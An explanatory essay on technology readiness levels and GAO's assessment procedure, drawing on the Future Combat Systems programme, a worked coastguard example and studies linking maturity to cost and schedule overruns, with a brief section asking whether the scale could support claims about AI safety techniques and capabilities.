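# Technology readiness assessment and what it can tell us about AI safety techniques and AI capabilities

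## What technology readiness means and why defence buyers began to measure it

Technology readiness assessment is a procedure for deciding, from test evidence, whether a new technology is mature enough to build into a larger system. Assessors pick out the system's critical technologies, meaning the elements that are new (or that the designers are using in a new way) and that the system needs in order to meet its requirements. They then give each one a technology readiness level, a rating from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles and little else, to 9, where the technology has worked in real operation. NASA devised the scale, and the US Department of Defense took it up after years of trouble with weapons that depended on unfinished technology. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes its spread to other agencies and to industries such as oil and gas,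 shipping and electronics. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress.)

### Future Combat Systems

The guide's cautionary case is an Army programme, Future Combat Systems. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* describes it as the largest and most ambitious purchase the Army had ever planned. It began in May 2003 as a family of eighteen new systems, which the Army later cut to fourteen. They included armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles, all on one information network. The Army wanted a force light enough to deploy quickly and strong enough to win, so it planned to replace armour with information that would let a crew detect the enemy and fire first. An active protection system would intercept incoming rockets, and a new lightweight armour would stop whatever got through.

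By March 2008 the Army had spent almost five years and $12 billion on development, and it expected the whole programme to cost $160.9 billion. GAO's *2009 Is a Critical Juncture for the Army's Future Combat System* (2008) found that only two of the 44 critical technologies had reached the maturity GAO thinks they should have when a programme starts.

That count depends on which level is treated as mature. GAO uses level 7, a prototype working in real conditions. Pentagon policy preferred level 7 but accepted level 6, a prototype working in realistic test conditions. Of the 44 technologies, 32 had reached at least level 6, leaving 12 immature by the laxer standard. But technologies were supposed to meet that standard before development started, and the Army had started in 2003, when it predicted that every critical technology would reach level 6 by 2006.

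The ratings did not rise steadily. The Army had lowered seven of them since the start, and eight technologies were at or below their 2003 levels of maturity. The software for merging readings from many sensors into one picture had moved only from level 4 to level 5 in nearly five years. GAO did not blame anyone for slow work. It thought that discovery is unpredictable and should therefore be finished before anyone designs vehicles around the result. It also worried about how shortfalls would combine. If the network, the active protection and the armour each fell 10 per cent short, the Army would first have to discover this, then work out how it affected a crew's chances of survival.

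The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat Systems programme in 2009. A GAO report of 16 March, quoted in Defense One's *Data packets* (2009), found that some critical technologies still had not reached the minimum acceptable maturity. That same month, Army leaders were describing the programme as "executed well", according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. On 6 April Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, recommended cancelling the vehicles, and on 23 June a Pentagon memorandum cancelled the brigade programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. GAO's guide gives the year as 2011, which is wrong for the programme as a whole but may refer to a remnant that was to pass some of the sensors, robots and network equipment on to infantry brigades. DOT&E, the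 Pentagon's testing office, describes a February 2011 memorandum that allowed one more brigade set of the network equipment and none after that.

Immature technology was only part of the reason the programme ended. Garamone's *Gates lays out defense budget recommendations* reported that Gates thought the vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned about close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the contract's fees gave the government little leverage over costs. The vehicles alone would cost more than $87 billion, and before spending it Gates wanted more confidence in the strategy, the requirements and the "maturity of the technologies". The first two complaints could have ended the programme even if its technology had been mature. But the readiness figures had shown for years that the Army was designing around things it did not yet know how to build. Defense News' *Future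 Combat Systems* later put the waste at roughly $18 billion.

The National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS), a weather satellite programme, had similar trouble. According to the GAO guide, the Departments of Defense and Commerce committed to developing and producing it when only 1 of its 14 critical technologies was mature. Further testing by the contractor then showed that one technology was less mature than its rating. Delays and higher costs followed. GAO blames both immature technology and optimistic cost estimates, which are hard to separate because nobody can confidently estimate the cost of finishing an immature technology.

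### How the scale reached the Pentagon

A NASA researcher drew up the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which had no formal definitions until 1989, according to the guide. By the late 1990s the scale had nine levels, and the Air Force Research Laboratory was using them to decide when a technology could move from the laboratory to a weapons programme.

GAO then used the scale in an audit, *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). GAO staff asked the managers of 23 technologies, some at companies such as Ford and some in weapons programmes, to rate how mature each technology had been when it entered a product's design. GAO found that products with more mature technologies had fared better, and recommended that the whole Department of Defense adopt the levels or something like them.

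Engineers usually know whether their device works, but much of GAO's explanation of why a scale was needed concerns the incentives to adopt technology before it was ready. The military's laboratories typically stopped paying at about level 5, once they had shown that an idea was feasible. Weapons programmes had far larger budgets, so unfinished technologies moved into them to find money. The programmes won funding by promising performance that no existing weapon offered, which made unproven parts attractive. A manager who asked for an extra year to finish a component risked losing the next phase's funding and perhaps the whole programme. Product managers at Ford could turn a technology down, but managers in the Army's troubled programmes mostly had to accept what they were given, often with little information about its state. A rating on a common scale gives such managers evidence they can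 cite when a technology isn't ready.

The Department of Defense generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but maintained that its managers could already refuse immature technology. GAO disputed this. A decade later, the department's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009) required a formal assessment of every acquisition programme at two gates, which are decision points that a project passes only by showing specified evidence. The first gate came before full-scale development and the second before production. By then, Congress had written a maturity requirement for major programmes into law at the first gate.

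The Army began developing Future Combat Systems in May 2003, four years after GAO's report, even though its own assessment a month earlier had found that none of the program's critical technologies had reached level 7. Ten were at level 6 and 42 were lower. (The list was longer than in 2008, so it is a coincidence that the figure was also 42 that year.)

### The nine levels

The table gives the Department of Defense's definitions in plainer words. They depend mostly on two terms. A *relevant environment* means test conditions that reproduce the parts of real use most likely to make the technology fail. An *operational environment* means the real conditions of use.

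| Level | What the developers can show | Where they have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Scientific research, paper studies |
| 2 | An idea for a practical use, still speculative | Paper studies |
| 3 | Proof of concept for separate elements | Analysis and laboratory tests |
| 4 | Basic components that work together in rough form | Laboratory |
| 5 | A more faithful assembly, with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
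| 6 | A representative model or prototype | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned design | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system, which has passed its tests | Expected conditions of use |
| 9 | The finished system | Real missions |

At each higher level, the test article resembles the final product more closely, works with more of the surrounding system, and is tested in more realistic conditions. A developer who improves only one of these has made little progress. For example, testing a finished-looking device on a laboratory bench, unconnected to anything else, does not show how it will behave in an aircraft.

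GAO's 1999 report illustrates the scale with an imaginary aircraft radio but skips levels 1, 2 and 4, which are filled in here from the general definitions. At level 1, the engineers know some physics that a better radio might use. At level 2, they have sketched such a radio on paper. At level 3, calculations and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. At level 4, the engineers connect the basic pieces in the laboratory to see whether they work together.

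At level 5, hand-built versions of all the basic elements work together. Engineers call the result a breadboard. It works like a radio but doesn't look like one, because its parts sit on a sheet of plywood, wired together by hand. At level 6, the team has built a proper but still generic model and shown that it works in the laboratory. For level 7, they put the components in a case close to the final design and fly them on a stand-in for the intended aircraft. For level 8, the radio takes its final form and runs in the cockpit of the actual aircraft alongside the other equipment. It reaches level 9 after several successful test missions. Unexpected problems can arise at any of these steps, and each one takes time to fix.

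The Army and its auditors disagreed about the step from level 6 to level 7. Army engineers on Future Combat Systems stopped tracking a technology once it reached level 6, because they considered everything after that to be integration rather than technology development. GAO objected that fitting a technology into the space, weight and power available where it will be used is largely what level 7 means. One radio in dispute was the Joint Tactical Radio System. The Army rated it at level 6, but the radio's own programme office held that three of its component technologies were not mature enough for the whole radio to get that rating. Engineers then found that the radio had problems with storage temperatures, shock and vibration on the Army's new vehicles, which bench tests of a generic model would probably not have revealed.

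The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. The GAO guide warns that "relevant" and "operational" mean different things in different organisations, and the definitions in its own appendix vary. NASA's one-line definition of level 6 puts the prototype in an operational environment, NASA's longer description puts it in a relevant one, and the Pentagon's table uses "relevant" throughout. There is also no single level at which a technology counts as ready. In 1999 the Air Force Research Laboratory regarded level 6 as an acceptable risk for launching a weapons programme and level 7 for the engineering phase that followed. Most of the leading companies that GAO visited wanted level 8 before putting a technology into a product. Space technology was an exception, because a device cannot get past level 6 without going into space.

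### Readiness, performance, risk and safety

A readiness level records how realistically someone has demonstrated a technology. It is easy to read more into the number than that.

A technology readiness level does not measure performance. A level 9 radio has worked on real missions, but it may still be heavier, more expensive or shorter in range than a rival at level 5. GAO reports that Ford brought a night-vision system for its Jaguar cars to level 8, but the vehicle team rejected it because it missed its cost target. A change meant to improve performance can even lower readiness. The Army rated its active protection system at level 6, then switched to a less mature concept that it believed would meet the requirements better. The rating fell to 5, though the switch may have been the right decision.

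A readiness level does not measure risk either. The GAO guide states that an assessment "does not measure or assign a risk level to a project", though it does identify one ingredient of risk. Risk also depends on things outside the technology, such as how much time and money remain and what happens if the part never works. People in the Pentagon who had used the levels told GAO in the 1990s that a low level could be acceptable on a programme with a generous schedule, while a technology the entire product depended on might need a higher level than usual.

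The nine readiness definitions do not cover harm to users or bystanders. Asbestos insulation would have earned a 9 on any ship of the 1950s, because it had worked in service for years and did what its buyers wanted. Assessors consider harm only if the technology's requirements address it. For example, the Army's active protection system destroys incoming rockets a short distance from a vehicle, which also throws fragments at anyone standing nearby. GAO noted that the Army still had to deal with the danger to bystanders and its own troops. The Army could demonstrate the interception in ever more realistic conditions without reducing that danger.

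### The same question about AI

Companies and regulators now face a version of the defence buyer's problem with artificial intelligence. An AI *model*, such as the kind behind chatbots, is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. An *agent* is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, browsers and files. A *safety technique* is a method meant to prevent or detect harmful behaviour or misuse of an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, whether useful or dangerous. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most advanced models).

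People make two kinds of claim about AI systems that sound like claims about readiness. One is that a safety technique works well enough to rely on. The other is that an agent can do a given job or could cause a given harm. In both cases the evidence mostly comes from tests that resemble real use to some degree, and somebody has to decide whether they resemble it closely enough, as weapons buyers did in 1999.

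Other parts would look strange, because the radio in a cockpit has a fixed design and a known job, while a company can replace an AI model within months. Users also find jobs for the model that nobody listed in advance, and some of them work hard to get around its safeguards. For a dangerous capability, a rating that is too low is also a risk because it falsely reassures people, and a test can produce one if it is too lenient or too poorly designed to draw the ability out. The scale came from hardware purchasing, where the serious mistake was to believe too early that something worked. It is an open question whether the scale can support claims about AI, where it may be just as serious a mistake to believe that something does *not* work.

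## How a technology readiness assessment is carried out

A technology readiness assessment produces a readiness level, and its rigor depends on the procedure, which sets who does the rating, which parts they rate, what conditions they assume and what evidence they accept. Federal agencies used the same nine levels for years without agreeing on a procedure. GAO wrote its guide partly to supply one, after consulting more than 180 experts between 2013 and 2019. The GAO procedure has five steps: plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, report, and use the findings.

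GAO judges an assessment by four qualities. It is credible if the assessors understood the requirements, the conditions of use and the other equipment the technology must work with. It is objective if it rests on trustworthy data and nobody inside or outside the programme has biased it. It is reliable if the assessors followed a disciplined process that others could repeat. It is useful if it is detailed enough to act on and reaches officials before they sign the contract.

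An imaginary purchase shows how the steps fit together. A coastguard wants a search aircraft with a new heat-sensing camera that can find a person in the sea at night and mark the spot on the crew's screen. The coastguard's board must decide whether to start designing the aircraft around the camera.

### Planning the assessment and choosing the team

The programme manager, or whoever is developing the technology, drafts the plan. It names the people who will use the result and defines the levels and what counts as a critical technology. GAO also wants the plan to specify how many tests a rating needs, whether the assessors must watch the tests themselves or can rely on written records, and what happens if the assessors disagree. A team that leaves these decisions until the results are in may end up choosing whatever standard the results meet.

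The team usually has three to five experts who know the technologies and have experience judging maturity. For a formal assessment, they should come from outside the programme, for example from laboratories, universities or other parts of the agency, and some may be retired. Their independence is limited, since the programme manager usually recruits them and supplies the documents they read. GAO's safeguards include signed statements of independence and a written record of each member's qualifications. If every qualified expert in a narrow field has ties to the programme, GAO suggests having a separate board review the team's work. Programme staff can still observe, because much of the benefit comes from the discussion that leads to a rating.

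The team reviews the plan too, and may ask for more time, money or people. If the date is fixed and no more people are available, GAO expects the team to narrow the assessment and document that it did so.

The coastguard's manager recruits an infrared specialist from a university, a retired flight-test engineer and a software engineer from another agency. They agree to accept written records of laboratory work, but they will interview the people who ran any flight test. They also want repeated trials, because one successful detection proves little.

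### Identifying the critical technologies

To count as critical, a technology must be both novel and needed, and GAO assesses this with two lists of questions. The technical questions are mostly about novelty. They ask, for example, whether anyone has modified the technology, expects it to do more than it has been shown to do, or plans to use it in an environment it wasn't designed for. The programmatic questions are mostly about consequences, such as whether a poor understanding of the technology could significantly affect cost, schedule or performance. If the answer to at least one question on each list is "yes", the technology becomes a candidate critical technology.

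To find candidates, assessors usually start from the work breakdown structure, a tree diagram that divides a product into smaller and smaller parts and lists the work each one requires. Programmes already keep one to track costs and schedules. Because it covers the whole product, assessors can go through it branch by branch instead of relying on someone's memory of which parts were difficult. But the Energy Department office that cleans up nuclear waste decided that the structure might miss some technologies in a treatment plant, so its assessors work from a flow diagram of the plant's processes.

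The coastguard's diagram shows the camera as part of the aircraft's mission equipment. The camera consists of a heat detector, a cooler for the detector, a steadying mount, detection software and a display. The detector is critical because it uses a new material and the camera cannot pick out a swimmer's head without it. The detection software is critical because it is also new and necessary. The cooler is an old design that has run for years in ground stations, but it is critical too because nobody has run it in a vibrating aircraft. The mount and display already do the same job on similar aircraft, so the team leaves them off the list of critical technologies and records why. It also leaves off a new touchscreen map because the crew could do without it.

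Assessors have to decide how finely to break down the system. GAO wants them to define each critical technology at a testable level, including any software it needs to show that it works. "The camera" is too broad, because assessors might not know which part was immature after a disappointing trial. A single chip inside the detector is too narrow, because nobody can tell from the chip alone whether the detector will pick out a swimmer.

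Choosing which technologies to assess is probably the easiest step to get wrong without anyone noticing, since the assessors may rate every technology on the list correctly and still leave out the one that later causes problems. Assessors commonly overlook a technology because they are familiar with it. The Army failed to identify all the critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system, and the Department of Defense attributed this partly to the Army's long experience with some of them. In 2015 the Navy assessed its Columbia class, a $126 billion plan for 12 nuclear missile submarines, and left out several technologies that GAO thought it should have listed as critical. GAO warned that Congress may not have had complete information about the risks as it committed more money. An overlong list also does harm, because it can draw resources away from the technologies that need the most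 work.

Identifying critical technologies requires judgement, even with a checklist. GAO has criticised NASA for too much subjectivity in how it identifies and assesses them, and NASA (2023) responded to that criticism. To address subjectivity, GAO mainly recommends keeping a written record that others can examine. If the team cannot agree on the list of critical technologies, its leader decides, and the final report includes the other views. The team and the manager revisit the list when the design, the requirements or the intended use changes.

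### Deriving the relevant environment

Levels 5 and 6 both call for tests in a relevant environment, which the assessors derive separately for each critical technology. They start from the real conditions of use and pick out the ones that could stop the technology from working. The tests can leave out the other conditions until level 7.

| Critical technology | Conditions most likely to defeat it | A suitable test |
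|---|---|---|
| Detector | Haze, fog, and warm water that hides a swimmer's heat | A cliff-top tower overlooking the sea, in bad weather and in warm months |
| Cooler | Vibration, thin air, heat on the runway | A vibrating table in a chamber that reproduces altitude and temperature |
| Detection software | Breaking waves, floating debris, seals, a moving viewpoint | Flights over rough water with dummies and decoys |

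All three technologies are in the same camera on the same aircraft, but a demanding test of one may be useless for assessing another. For example, testing the camera on a vibrating table provides no information about its seals.

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) gives a real example of this reasoning, about missile sensors. Testing a sensor from a tower overlooking a target may be enough for level 5 if the tower gives the right viewpoint and range and motion is unimportant. But motion almost always matters to a missile's guidance, so developers normally carry the sensor on an aircraft to reach level 5, and demonstrate it on a prototype or stand-in missile to reach level 6. The coastguard can justify testing from a tower only because the mount, already proven on other aircraft, will hold the detector steady.

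The guidebook is more explicit than GAO about how broad testing must be. It defines a relevant environment as "a set of stressing conditions" that represents the full range of intended uses, and it rules out relying on a few demonstrations in favourable conditions. Since developers can rarely test everything, they may test the important uses and cover the rest with accepted methods of analysis. Such analysis works better for some technologies than for others. Engineers can calculate how a cooler will behave at a temperature between two they have tested, but they have no comparable theory to predict whether software will mistake a seal for a swimmer in seas unlike those in the tests.

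For information technology, GAO considers the environment to include the data, the other software the system must work with, and the likely attackers and their methods, as well as the physical surroundings.

### Assessing the evidence

Before rating anything, the team meets the programme manager to confirm the definitions and agree what evidence would be enough for each level. Higher levels require stronger evidence. For level 3, laboratory measurements that the developers have compared with their predictions are enough. For level 6, the team needs results from a prototype close to the planned system in performance, weight and size. It also needs to know who ran the tests, what went wrong and how the conditions differed from real use. The team should interview the people who ran the tests and check for itself that the item tested and the test conditions were acceptable.

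GAO also asks for enough consistent repetitions to reach statistical significance. A few trials can be enough if a design far exceeds its requirement, but the smaller the margin, the more trials it needs.

The team agrees on a level if the evidence is good enough. If there are gaps, it asks the manager for more evidence, sometimes repeatedly. Occasionally it declines to give a rating because the tests were too unrealistic and the results were inconclusive. Some agencies use a calculator, a standard questionnaire that produces a level from the answers. Supporters like its consistency, while critics worry that assessors will fill it in without thinking.

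The coastguard's developers have built a prototype camera close to the planned size and weight. Inside it, the cooler has run for hundreds of hours on the vibrating table, and from the tower the detector has repeatedly picked out dummies in fog and over warm water. The team rates both components at level 6. The manager had proposed level 7 for the detector because the prototype had also flown on a borrowed aircraft. The flight-test engineer interviews the crew and learns that all four flights were on clear, calm nights, so the team decides the flights did not represent real use. The team rates the detection software at only level 4. It works well on recordings from real rescues, but according to the test records it has run only on a desktop computer, unconnected to the aircraft's other systems.

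A large programme may have a hundred critical technologies, which assessors can group to keep the work manageable. Each group takes the level of its least mature member. The coastguard's camera is at level 4 under this *minimum rule*.

### The report and the reply to it

The team leader writes up the rating for each technology and cites the evidence precisely enough for a reader to look it up. The programme manager and technical staff then check the facts. If they find a mistake, the leader corrects the report with the team's agreement and logs how each point was resolved.

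In a formal assessment, management must also accept or dispute the ratings in writing. An official who disagrees can attach a memorandum, which must include supporting evidence such as analyses or test documents. Decision-makers can then see the dispute as well as the rating.

The coastguard's manager points out that the software has already run for two weeks on the type of processor the aircraft will carry, and the team leader corrects the report. The manager also argues that recordings from real rescues should count as a relevant environment. The team keeps the rating at 4 because nobody has yet connected the software to even a simulation of the aircraft's other systems. Both the report and the manager's objection go to the coastguard's board.

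### After a low rating

Managers can continue a programme after a low rating by choosing another technology, changing the requirement, or developing the original technology further under a maturation plan. GAO calls it unacceptable to discover that a technology is immature and then assume that it will mature on schedule.

A maturation plan lists the tests and other work needed to bring an immature technology to the required level. It states which results would justify each higher rating, who is responsible, and what the work will cost. It also names backup technologies and "off-ramps", meaning what the programme will do if the results fall short at a decision point. Managers revise the plan as results come in. They cannot estimate the cost from the readiness levels alone, because moving from level 6 to level 7 may take a very different amount of work from moving from level 3 to level 4.

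The Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft programme suggests that backup technologies are valuable. None of the aircraft's four critical technologies was mature when development began in 2004, but the programme had a mature alternative for each one that would still meet the minimum requirements. After an assessment in 2006 found the original four immature, the programme changed its list of critical technologies. The contract still grew by $1.2 billion, and the contractors expected delays of 7 to 14 months. GAO thinks the assessment probably exposed the risks in time to limit the damage, but acknowledges that nobody can say what would have happened if the Navy had kept the original technologies.

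The coastguard could buy older software that marks every warm object and leaves the crew to decide which ones are people, or it could accept a lower detection rate in rough seas. Its board decides instead to wait a year and pay for a maturation plan. The developers will first connect the newer software to simulated aircraft systems, which should bring it to level 5. They will then install it in the prototype and fly over dummies in rough water to reach level 6. If the software still gives too many false alarms at the end of the year, the coastguard will fit the older software.

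### Formal assessments and self-assessments

A formal assessment informs a decision at a gate. It takes too much time and money to repeat often, and experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for only one to six months. GAO therefore encourages lighter "knowledge-building" assessments between gates. The project's own staff can use these to find gaps, compare designs or check whether a technology is ready for a formal assessment, and management doesn't have to reply formally. The staff must still weigh the evidence objectively. A programme that has kept good records of these assessments may be able to meet a gate's requirements by having outsiders validate the records, without a new assessment.

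The two kinds of assessment can overlap. In July 2019 an independent Navy team examined two contractors' prototypes for a radar-jamming pod, working partly from the contractors' own self-assessments. GAO classes this as a knowledge-building assessment, although the Navy said it was as rigorous as a formal one. The results helped the programme choose a faster way to buy the pod.

Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a Pentagon office, OE-I, that set minimum entry and exit levels for its projects and required teams to submit a self-assessment with their proposals. The levels came from a broader framework that, according to MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), covers technology, manufacturing, requirements, the commitment of buyers and the willingness of troops to adopt the product. Applicants for funding have a reason to rate themselves generously, so their self-assessments need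 more outside checking than one a team writes for its own use.

### How the Pentagon's procedure differs

The Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook adopts GAO's five steps and four qualities, often word for word. The guidebook only makes recommendations, although the laws and policies it describes are binding. Its definition of a critical technology is broader than GAO's, since an area of major technological risk can qualify even if nothing about it is new. The department issued another edition in February 2025.

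The largest difference is in how independent the assessment is of the programme manager. Under GAO's procedure, the leader of the expert team writes the report. The 2023 guidebook repeats that instruction, but its list of duties has the programme manager prepare the report, with the experts contributing their findings. The manager also assigns the experts, in consultation with a senior Pentagon office and with higher-level approval. PPI's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance*, which summarises earlier Pentagon guidance, also has the manager conduct the assessment with help from independent experts. The main outside check comes afterwards, when the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering reviews the report and separately advises the official who makes the decision.

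The Pentagon's standard for starting full-scale development is level 6, while GAO's is level 7. Only the coastguard's detection software would fall short of the Pentagon's standard, but none of its three technologies would meet GAO's. The law lets the deciding official waive the Pentagon's requirement if it would hinder critical national security objectives, but the official must explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days.

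Some major programmes no longer need a separate readiness report if officials carry out an independent technical risk assessment, which covers technology as one of eight areas. These programmes must still assess and document the maturity of their critical technologies. In 2023, the department had no formal policy on maturation plans. The guidebook describes GAO's method for writing these plans, and programmes can decide whether to use it.

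## Whether technical maturity predicts how a programme turns out

Gates based on readiness levels are worthwhile only if programmes that start with immature technology turn out worse. In its 1999 audit, GAO compared 23 technologies from six companies and five weapon programmes. The technologies had entered product development at levels ranging from 2 to 9. Programmes whose key technologies had reached levels 6 to 8 by that point met their cost, schedule and performance targets, or were on course to. Programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns and delays.

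| Product | Level of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition, a small anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

GAO picked the companies because they had a reputation for developing advanced products quickly, so it was bound to find good results there. All the commercial technologies fell into the high-readiness group, which means that comparing mature with immature technology is largely comparing companies with the Pentagon. Managers rated the technologies in retrospect, when many already knew how their products had fared. GAO attributed Comanche's troubles only partly to its technologies. The submunition overran by less than Comanche did, although its technologies were less mature.

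The figures also depend on when a programme officially starts. Hughes waited more than ten years for the solar cells to mature before developing its satellite, and Ford spent ten years on the Jaguar's voice controls. The table counts neither period as a delay, but an Army programme that did the same work after its official start would have looked ten years late.

Two of the weapon programmes, the Virginia class submarine and the Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, are fairer comparisons with Comanche because they had the same buyer. GAO reported in 1999 that both had followed something like the commercial approach and had so far avoided problems with key technologies. It had counted the amphibious vehicle as a success too early. The Marine Corps later renamed it the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, and GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2005) lists it among programmes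 that had held their design reviews with immature technologies. By 2006 its estimated unit cost had risen 36 per cent.

### Comparisons across the Pentagon's programmes

In 2003 GAO began assessing dozens of major weapon programmes every year, which gave it a larger sample. In these reports a programme counts as mature only if all its critical technologies had reached level 7 when development began. The next table combines the 2005 figures with those from GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) and its 2007 assessment.

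| Assessment | Share of programmes that started mature | Cost growth after an immature start | Cost growth after a mature start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 15% | 41% | 9% |
| 2006 | 10% | 34.9% | 4.8% |
| 2007 | 16% | 32.3% | 2.6% |

The gap in delays was much smaller. In 2005, programmes with immature technologies were running 13 months late on average (13 per cent of their planned schedules), and those with mature technologies were running 7 months late (9 per cent).

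The Pentagon objected to the 2006 comparison because its own policy required only level 6. When GAO repeated the comparison using level 6, the share of programmes that counted as mature at the start rose to 23 per cent, but their average cost growth also rose, from 4.8 to 18.8 per cent. This suggests that starting at level 7 rather than level 6 helps limit cost growth, though the 4.8 per cent figure comes from only a tenth of the 52 programmes GAO assessed that year, or about five.

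The three years are not independent tests, because GAO calculated overall cost growth each year from a set of 26 programmes, and 18 of the 26 in the 2006 set had also been in the 2005 set. The averages also give more weight to expensive programmes. Future Combat Systems and the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, both started with immature technologies, and together made up more than half the projected cost of the 2006 set. But these two programmes do not explain the whole gap. GAO also published simple averages for growth in unit cost, which count every programme equally. In 2006 these were 19.8 per cent for programmes that started with immature technologies and 2.8 per cent for those that started with mature ones.

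Another bias probably works in the opposite direction, because most of the programmes were unfinished and overruns tend to come late. Among 29 programmes that had completed development, costs had grown by 28.3 per cent, and about 20 percentage points of that growth came after the main design review. In 2006, sixteen programmes had yet to reach that review. All sixteen had started with immature technologies, and their overruns were likely to get worse.

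### Statistical studies

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, studied 28 NASA programmes. They measured how far each one ran past its first schedule estimate:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) ÷ first estimate × 100

A project scheduled to take four years that took six has slipped by 50 per cent. Average slippage was 78 per cent for NASA programmes that began at level 4, 57 per cent at level 5, 20 per cent at level 6, 19 per cent at level 7 and 7 per cent at level 8. Most of the improvement comes between levels 5 and 6, and almost none between 6 and 7, so for NASA's schedules the Pentagon's threshold of level 6 looks about as good as GAO's threshold of level 7.

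The researchers fitted a curve to these averages, in which *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718:

average slippage = 8.29 × *e*^(−0.56 × level)

Each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43 per cent. The curve fits well, with an R² of 0.94 (a perfect fit would be 1), but it is fitted to only five averages, one for each level, which hide large differences between programmes that started at the same level. At every level, including 4, at least one programme finished almost on time, while the curve for the worst cases falls from roughly 210 per cent slippage at level 4 to about 20 per cent at level 8. A low rating therefore predicts how a group of programmes will do better than it predicts how any one of them will do.

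Dubos and colleagues averaged the levels of each programme's components, weighted by their share of the cost, and rounded down, so they also did not test the minimum rule. A cheap but essential component at level 3 would hardly have changed the average.

Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) tried a similar method on weapons programmes in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*. They started with 128 programmes from GAO's reports, found enough data on 54, and drew 32 at random, with equal numbers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint programmes. They grouped the programmes by maturity and found that schedule slippage and unit cost growth fell as maturity rose. The curves for both had an R² of about 0.99 for the period up to the design review.

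A later study did not support the result for cost. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) concluded that meeting GAO's standard for technology affected the schedule but not the cost. It also concluded that meeting GAO's standard for design, which depends on the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. In a dissertation with the same title, Katz also reported a lack of evidence that the Pentagon's own maturity guidance made any difference to cost or schedule.

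This is nearly the reverse of GAO's result, which showed a wide gap in cost and a narrow one in delay. The weighting may explain part of the conflict, because a few enormous overruns can dominate a cost-weighted average without reflecting a pattern across programmes. Walan, in *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, agreed that earlier research had linked a system's overall maturity to schedule but had not shown a statistically significant link to cost growth. Walan then combined the ratings of a system's technologies into a new measure that did predict cost growth. That is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if the measure predicted the costs of programmes that began after Walan devised it.

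The evidence that low readiness goes with late delivery is fairly good, then, and the evidence on cost is mixed.

### Ambition, complexity and management

The studies above show only that immature technology and programme trouble tend to occur together. The National Academies' *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012) makes a stronger, causal claim when it calls the maturity of technology at the start "a critical determinant of the program's success".

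Ambition could lead to both immature technology and delays. A military service that wants a weapon far better than any existing one has to use unproven technology, and it also has to solve harder design and integration problems, which would cause delays even if every component worked. GAO noted in 2006 that the Pentagon kept pursuing revolutionary advances where it could have made incremental ones. Complexity could have a similar effect, since a system with more new parts is more likely to include an immature one and has more connections that can go wrong. Dubos and colleagues named complexity and the programme manager's experience as likely reasons for the spread in their data.

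Management is the hardest of these to separate from readiness. In GAO's 1999 cases, the teams that waited for mature technology were also free to refuse a component, while Comanche's managers had fixed requirements that forced them to include advanced sensors and avionics. A team that skips the technology work has probably skipped other work too. GAO's 2006 review found that nearly 80 per cent of programmes had not fully followed the Pentagon's process for building a business case before they committed to development.

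Poor estimating may matter too. All these studies measure how far a programme's time or cost departed from its first estimate, rather than the total time or cost. An immature programme with a realistic schedule would therefore look like a success in any of these datasets. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programmes at levels 4 and 5 finished on time, and guessed that the managers had allowed extra time from the start.

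These doubts matter less if ratings are used as a warning than if they are used as a gate that programmes must pass. A low rating can predict trouble whatever the cause, but a gate improves results only if holding a programme back changes something that affects them. It could do so even if ambition is the real cause, because a manager who cannot pass with an unproven sensor may accept a more modest one. If the real cause is weak management, the gate will do less, and managers may simply learn to produce better ratings. A clean test would need many programmes of similar ambition and complexity, only some of which had to pass a strict gate, and the Pentagon doesn't buy enough large weapons for that.

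### The legal gate

A US law enacted in January 2006 required the responsible official to certify that a major programme's technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment" before the programme could pass Milestone B, the decision that starts full development. The Pentagon treats this standard as level 6.

In December 2024 Congress changed the certification to a list of "factors to be considered". As amended then, section 4252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lists fifteen factors, and demonstration in a relevant environment is the second. The official must confirm that the decision took all of them into account before approving the programme. On a plain reading, though, the official could conclude that nobody had demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment and still approve the programme.

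The amendment also deleted the national security waiver that the Pentagon's 2023 guidebook describes. This did not make the law stricter, because there is no longer a certification to waive. Under the old law, the budget documents of a programme with a waiver had to state prominently that it had not met all the requirements. The amended section does not require such a statement.

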